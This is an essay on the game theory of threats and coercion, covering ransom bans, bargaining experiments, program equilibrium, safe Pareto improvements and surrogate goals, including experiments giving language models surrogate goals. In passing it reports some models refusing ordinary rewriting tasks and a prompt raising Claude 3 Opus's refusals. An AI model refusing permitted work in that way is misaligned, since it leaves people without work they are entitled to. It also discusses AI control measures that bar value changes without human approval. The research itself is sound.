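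The ban has a reasonable chance of deterring attackers who choose their victims, because they can tell a school from a private company. For the same reason, it may lead them to choose other victims instead. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, warns in *Will you have to report paying a ransom?* that private companies outside the ban may become more of a target. Jenkins describes a similar shift in Argentina in the 1970s, when guerrillas turned to corporations because the government refused to deal with kidnappers. The corporations paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

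### An experiment with a destructive option

Unlike field data, an experiment can show how the same people would have bargained without a threat. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, recruited 742 Americans to bargain online in pairs. Each pair had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by exchanging proposals. If they failed to agree, each person got a known fallback payment. Participants played up to 11 rounds with different fallbacks, and the program paired them anew each round within groups of twelve.

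In one version, if the negotiation failed, one player could destroy the other's entire payment, but doing so reduced that player's own payment to 9 tokens. In another version, the player first had to activate this option, and could do so during the negotiation, in view of the other player. A player who cared only about money would never use it, because every fallback was worth at least 30 tokens.

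The option reduced the two players' combined earnings by a little over 3 per cent, or 3.7 per cent when its holder had to activate it. In the first version, the player under threat lost 2.5 tokens per round on average, and the holder lost 0.6, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. Holders got better terms when the players agreed, but some then used the option, and many pairs made deals that left them with less in total than their fallbacks. Where a deal was wasteful, the option raised the rate of agreement by 10 percentage points, or 24 when holders had to activate it, but it did not make useful deals more common.

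Most players under threat had little reason to fear the option, since 85 per cent of holders never used it. But they didn't learn until the end whether anyone had used it, so they couldn't correct their fears from experience, and most groups overestimated the danger. After a holder activated the option, the other player's offers rose by about 8 tokens. The players faced strangers, with no record of how other targets had responded and no norm to rely on, and many gave in.

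Some holders profited from threats. When the player under threat had a fallback of 60 tokens and the holder had one of 30, activating the option cost relatively little and could do the most damage. There, holders in the version with activation earned 6.7 tokens more than players without the option, and the players under threat lost 9.8. The average over all cases does not show this, but a threatener who can choose its targets would look for such cases.

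Whether a norm could stop the holders also depends on their motives. Asked afterwards why they had used the option, 29 per cent said retaliation, 26 per cent curiosity and 22 per cent anger. People who act out of curiosity or anger may carry out threats even in a population where threats gain them nothing, so targets would have to keep refusing despite such people. The stakes in this experiment were a few dollars, though, and a curious player might be more careful with a real company or a real hostage.

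### Coordinating targets and binding them

A norm of refusal can coordinate targets by giving each a reason to expect that the others will refuse. It can also commit them, making them refuse even when they would do better to concede. Which effect matters depends on how many threats the threatener can carry out.

Suppose a gang demands 4 units from each of 1,000 shops and threatens to burn down any that refuse, which would lose the owner 10 units. The gang can burn only 100 shops, and picks them at random from those that refuse. If 100 or fewer refuse, the gang burns them all. If 500 refuse, each has a one in five chance of burning and loses 2 units on average, so refusing is better than paying. At 250 refusals, the average loss equals the 4 units demanded. Once shopkeepers expect more refusals than that, each of them does better by refusing, so the rest will refuse too. If all 1,000 refuse,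 each loses only 1 unit on average, even if the gang burns as many shops as it can.

Here the shopkeepers only need to coordinate, through a meeting or a public pledge that they believe, and afterwards nobody has to act against their own interest. Paying is just as stable, though, because a shopkeeper who expects everyone else to pay should pay too.

In the running example, the threatener can carry out every threat, so a target facing a committed threatener loses 6 more units by refusing than by conceding, however many others refuse. A norm of refusal therefore has to commit the target to refusing, through a legal penalty, fear of disgrace, or pride. An individual reputation for refusing can also commit a target, but only if the target expects to meet threateners who know of it.

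Commitment to refusal can greatly reduce the population's average loss. If everyone refuses and 2 per cent of targets a year receive a threat by mistake, the average loss is 0.2 units, compared with 4 if everyone concedes and gets one threat a year. But the few targets that receive those threats lose 10 units each to protect the rest. If refusal stays below the threshold, the norm no longer has even this justification, because it stops no threats and each target it commits loses 6 units more than by conceding. The American hostages may have been in this position if their captors took them without regard to nationality and could still collect ransoms for enough of the others.

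A norm can also allow exceptions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets would lose 50 units from the harm instead of 10. The norm could let these 100 concede and commit the other 900 to refusing. The threatener would still lose half a unit per threat on average, and if it mistakenly threatened one of the 100, that target would lose 4 units instead of 50. But this works only if the threatener can't recognise the 100. If it can, it will threaten only them and collect 4 units from each. Attackers can recognise a hospital, so a ban that lets hospitals pay when lives are at risk would give attackers a reason to choose hospitals and put lives at risk.

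## Conditional commitments that limit the damage of threats

Even under a strong norm of refusal, the few targets that are threatened anyway suffer the full harm. Some conditional commitments reduce that harm without requiring the parties to agree on when a target should concede. In a conditional commitment, what one party binds itself to do depends on what the other has bound itself to do. Most research on these commitments concerns artificial agents, because a program's decision rule can be inspected, unlike a person's.

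### Rules that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz studied the basic setting in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Both parties simultaneously submit computer programs that will act for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes Preston McAfee's 1984 program, which cooperates if the other player's program has identical code and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate.

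The same device can support a threat. In the demand for 4 units, suppose both programs see the same coin toss, and the parties submit these rules:

- The target's program pays 4 units on heads and nothing on tails, provided the threatener's program is the expected one. It refuses any other program.
- The threatener's program demands 4 units on heads and nothing on tails, provided the target's program is the expected one. Against any other program it always makes the demand, and executes the threat if refused.

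The target loses 2 units on average and the threatener gains 2. A target that submitted a different program would lose at least 4, and a threatener that did so would gain nothing, so the two programs are in equilibrium. With a biased coin, any average payment from 0 to 4 units can be stable in the same way.

Adam Kalai and three co-authors published a general result of this kind, a commitment folk theorem, in 2010. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises such theorems as showing that any payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium if each party gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. The folk theorem for repeated games reaches the same conclusion, but the commitment versions need only a single encounter. Mutual transparency therefore makes a coerced payment as stable as no payment, and gives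 the parties no reason to settle on one policy.

The parties may also fail to reach any equilibrium. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two people each use an assistant program to arrange a meeting between them. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0. Suppose each person thinks the other will probably submit an accommodating program, which asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own. The best reply is a program that always insists. Both people submit one and never meet, so in effect they have both lost a commitment race. Each program could read the other, but neither had instructions to act on what it read.

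### Burning one unit instead of inflicting ten

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to soften such failures. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were, and leaves someone better off in at least one case. It is "safe" because the parties can adopt it without estimating how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

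Two states that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would. Suppose the territory is worth 10, each side would lose 2 by fighting, and the first state would win 60 per cent of the time. War is worth 4 to the first state and 2 to the second, while the lottery is worth 6 and 4. If the states would have made a deal instead of fighting, they keep that deal and hold no lottery.

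A surrogate goal applies the idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

In the running example, the target hands its decision to an agent and gives the agent an additional aim of stopping the threatener from burning 1 unit of the threatener's own money. The agent must care about this exactly as much as about the original harm of 10 units. The threatener can now threaten to burn 1 unit instead of harming the target. It still demands 4 units, the agent concedes just as often, and a refusal still leaves the threatener 1 unit worse off.

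| Chance that the agent concedes | Threatener's average, with either threat | Target's average, original threat | Target's average, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | −8.8 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | −7 | −2 |
| 90% | 3.5 | −4.6 | −3.6 |
| 100% | 4 | −4 | −4 |

The threatener has the same reason to make threats as before, and the target does better unless it always concedes. The two parties don't have to agree on which row is right.

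*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) mentions two advantages of surrogate goals over other commitments. First, a surrogate goal takes nothing from the threatener, whereas a commitment to refuse all threats hurts the threatener and so gives it a reason to resist or ignore the commitment. Second, a target with a surrogate goal doesn't have to judge how much the threatener could otherwise have extracted, as it would if it offered a fixed sum to be left alone.

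The threatener is indifferent between the two threats, so it may still choose the harmful one. The target could concede slightly less often to the original threat, but if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal through incompetence, the target has changed its response to a real danger. The target could instead let the threatener burn slightly less, say 0.9 units. The threatener would then prefer the surrogate threat, but that threat would also be slightly more profitable. Under the probabilistic rule, the limit on how often the target can concede would therefore fall from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent.

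The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the burnt money. If it suspects that the agent won't care because nobody gets hurt, it will stay with the original threat.

### Raising one's demands because conflict has become cheap

That suspicion would often be justified. Suppose the target conceded half the time before the arrangement. Once refusing no longer exposes it to harm, its best policy is never to concede, because it then loses nothing whatever the threatener does. The threatener's average payoff falls from 1.5 units to −1. A threatener that foresees this will reject the arrangement, just as DiGiovanni's Clippy stayed out of a bargaining procedure that would have freed its opponent to demand more.

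So the threatener needs some assurance that the arrangement won't make the target bargain harder. Researchers have proposed two conditions, though they don't consider the definitions settled. Participation independence requires a party to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence requires a party to make the demands it would have made if it hadn't expected the other side to take part.

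A target can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose its agent refuses everyone, including threateners who ignore the surrogate goal, but the target chose this policy only because it expected threateners to switch to burning money. A threatener that has already committed gets −1 with either threat, so it loses nothing by switching. It would still have been better off facing a target that hadn't counted on the switch. Whether threateners should insist on the second condition is an open question.

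If a target both adopts a surrogate goal and decides how often to refuse threats, the order matters. A target that already has the surrogate goal regards burnt money as a real loss, so it has a reason to be careful when it decides how often to refuse. If it decides first and adds the surrogate goal afterwards, it knows when deciding that it will bear none of the harm.

### Programs that renegotiate

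DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements in a different way, without giving anyone a new goal. Each party submits a program with two parts. One is a default, which is whatever program the party would have submitted anyway. The other is a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both parties and better for one. The program then follows these steps:

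1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It compares what the two renegotiation functions would put in place of that outcome.
4. If both give the same replacement, it plays its part in the replacement. Otherwise it does what its default would have done against the other default.

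In the scheduling example, each program's default is to accept only its owner's favourite slot. If both renegotiation functions replace a missed meeting with slot 3, the meeting takes place in slot 3, and each person gets 1 instead of 0.

A party has little reason to avoid such a program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or specifies a different replacement, the party gets what it would have got from its default. If the replacements match, it gets at least as much. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under two assumptions each party will use some renegotiating program, whatever it believes about how the other will bargain. The first is that a party choosing between equally good programs prefers the one that leaves more room for coordination. The second is that each party is certain nobody will punish it merely for being willing to renegotiate.

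The second assumption rules out an opponent that becomes more demanding because it takes willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that it would be odd to punish a program for this willingness if it behaves no differently towards you. That is reasonable for two programs meeting once, but less obviously so for governments or firms, whose rivals look for signs of how much they fear a conflict.

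### When the parties prefer different improvements

Renegotiation can recreate the original problem. If one person wants to replace every missed meeting with slot 1 and the other with slot 2, their functions don't match and the meeting still fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for one party without being worse for the other. The first person can announce slot 1 and everything no better than slot 1 for either of them, which includes slot 3. If the second person does the same with slot 2, the sets overlap at slot 3. If the second person accepts slot 1, the first still gets slot 1 and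 its payoff of 3.

The sets also have to depend on the other program. Suppose the first person adds slot 3 as a fallback for everyone. Some opponents would have accepted an outcome worth 2 to the first person, but the selection rule might now choose slot 3 instead, because it is in the overlap. So the program offers the fallback only to opponents from whom the first person would otherwise get less than slot 3 is worth.

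The parties must share a selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this adds no new conflict, because a party could get any benefit of a different rule by announcing a different set instead. Choosing a rule is therefore closer to a coordination problem, like agreeing on a programming language.

Such programs guarantee each party at least its lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The pair of these lowest payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. The next table gives it for four of the examples, allowing for lotteries between outcomes.

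| Example | If both insist | Guaranteed with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Samin's game of Chicken | −100 and −100 | −1 and −1 |
| Dividing 10 units, of which player 2 can get at most 6 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Demand for 4 units, target first | −10 and −1 | −4 and 0 |

In Chicken, the guarantee removes almost all the damage because it leaves each driver no worse off than if they had swerved and the other had kept going. When two players divide 10 units and their claims add up to 11.25, the guarantee saves 4 units for player 1 but nothing for player 2, whose worst efficient outcome is no better than failing to agree.

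The proof assumes that the other side won't respond to the fallback by withdrawing anything it would otherwise have accepted. This should hold because the outcomes a party adds give the other side no more than its guaranteed minimum or what it would have got anyway, whichever is higher. A more generous fallback could tempt the other side to withdraw something. If the first person also accepted slot 2, for example, the second would have a reason to stop accepting slot 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because parties can have beliefs that lead them to do no better than the minimum.

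The setting is also idealised. The parties know each other's payoffs, submit their programs simultaneously, and can read each other's code exactly.

Renegotiation can also weaken deterrence. In the last row of the table, a threatener that meets a firm refusal ends up with 0 instead of −1, so a failed threat no longer leaves it worse off than making none. If a target concedes 19 per cent of the time, threatening it loses 0.05 units on average without renegotiation but gains 0.76 with it. The theorem takes each party's beliefs about the other's program as given, so it doesn't account for threats that renegotiation itself attracts. A surrogate goal doesn't have this problem, because the threatener still burns its unit.

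### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Both methods described so far require one party to see how the other decides, but courts and rivals can usually see only what a party did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore looks for improvements that need only promises an observer can check afterwards.

In the main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, either by announcement or by sending its navy. Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better for a country than any claim to the full seaway, whatever the other does. That leaves a game of Chicken in which each country either announces a claim to the disputed part or sends its navy there. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each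 gets −10.

Each country may expect to be the one that gets 5, or may claim to expect it. They then can't agree on a single outcome in advance, because no outcome is worth more than 7 in total. But they can agree to play a substitute, called a token game in the paper. Each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. Beforehand, they promise to carry out a particular outcome, or a lottery between outcomes, for each combination.

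| What the papers say | Original payoffs | Substitute payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announce" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Every substitute payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. The paper's last row has −5.5, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can get by tossing a coin to choose between announcing and fighting. The additional value comes from actions that neither country would choose on its own. If both claim the full seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the one using its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. If they swap roles so that one country uses its navy two times in three, that country averages 5 and the other averages 2.

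The argument works only if players treat games with the same structure alike, so that a country that would have sent its navy writes "navy". If a party expects the other side to play as before, multiplying its own payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant gives it no reason to change its choice. But a government might be bolder when a clash gives it a payoff of −4 instead of −10, and its rival might expect that. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume this doesn't happen.

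They also consider two other kinds of promise. In disarmament, parties give up certain actions, but deciding whether a game has an improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Token games with lotteries don't have this difficulty. The other kind requires the parties to reveal credibly what they would have done by default and to act on that jointly. If they can all do this, an improvement exists whenever some wasteful outcome remains after they discard every action that is always worse than another.

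### Adding money and an outside bettor

A theorem in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper implies that token games don't help in the demand for 4 units, even if the parties can pay each other. The two parties' payoffs add up to 0, the highest total available, both when the target concedes and when nobody makes a threat. Neither party can gain in those cases unless the other loses, so a safe improvement has to leave the target's payoffs of −4 and 0 unchanged. The substitute must also keep the target's payoffs in proportion, so −10 has to stay −10. A surrogate goal turns −10 into 0, but that changes what the target itself would want to do, so the target needs an agent with an added goal.

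The parties can also get around the obstacle by involving an outside bettor. They promise that if their choices would have led the threatener to inflict the harm, the target will instead pay 10 units and the threatener 1 unit to whoever holds a security. They sell this security beforehand and split the price. A bettor who thinks the harm would occur one time in ten should pay up to 1.1 units, so each party gains up to 0.55 whatever happens next. Apart from this gain, the parties' payoffs are the same as before in every case, but the 11 units go to the security's holder instead of being destroyed.

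The scheme works only if the sale doesn't affect how the parties play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore require that the parties make no other commitments first, that the bettor can't influence them, and that they don't learn the price until afterwards. In the running example, the scheme also pays the threatener 0.55 units for being in a position to make a threat, which could encourage people to seek that position.

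To see how common safe improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs, from 3 to 9 actions per player.

| What the parties can do | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on one outcome | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Give delegates new goals | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Play a token game | 9.0% | 3.2% |
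| Play a token game and burn money | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Play a token game and pay each other | 46.3% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements possible in about five times as many games, but in most of those games only one player can gain. Where both can gain, they prefer different improvements 63 per cent of the time, compared with only about 3 per cent when the players instead give their delegates new goals. The games are random and may not resemble real disputes, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

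### Training language models to mind burnt money

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give a language model a surrogate goal. They prepared 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an advertisement. The default threat is to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

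The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the default threat. The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer default ones.
- A three-step procedure uses separate conversations. The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding default threat. In a new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, it responds to the rewritten version.
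- A variant of that procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023 or 2024 and now several generations old. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario and measured the squared difference between the two rates of giving in, corrected for sampling noise. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to the target behaviour, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across models. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

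A surrogate goal also shouldn't change anything else. A model that really cared about burnt money might campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could prevent money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall.

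These results depend on instructions that told the models when to give in. The researchers added them because, in early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. More importantly, the experiment had no threatener. It shows that a model can treat the two threats nearly alike, which a surrogate goal requires, but not that an opponent would believe this and switch to the harmless threat. Each scenario also had an obvious surrogate and only two possible answers. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the right behaviour is much harder to define when a threat draws in a third party, or when the target can defend itself by means other than refusing.

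### Closing off the option by accident

A safe Pareto improvement can't help parties whose commitments rule it out. Suppose two artificial agents each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, and each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own. The successors can still avoid the worst outcome if both are allowed to renegotiate, but not if their instructions allow only the demand.

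A sensible precaution can have the same effect. To keep an AI system under control, a developer might forbid it to change its values without human approval. That would also stop it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach a human. An exception for surrogate goals would solve this, but only if someone thought of it in advance and the system couldn't use it as a pretext for other changes.

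Researchers largely expect highly capable agents to find such improvements by themselves, since they all stand to gain. They worry more about earlier decisions, made by people or by less capable systems, that remove the option before anyone capable considers it. How early a party must act is still unclear. The guarantee for renegotiating programs assumes that both sides submit their programs simultaneously, and nobody has established how much of it holds when one side moves first. A party may have to adopt a surrogate goal before either side makes any other bargaining commitment, because a threatener that has already bound itself to inflict the original harm can no longer switch to burning its own money.
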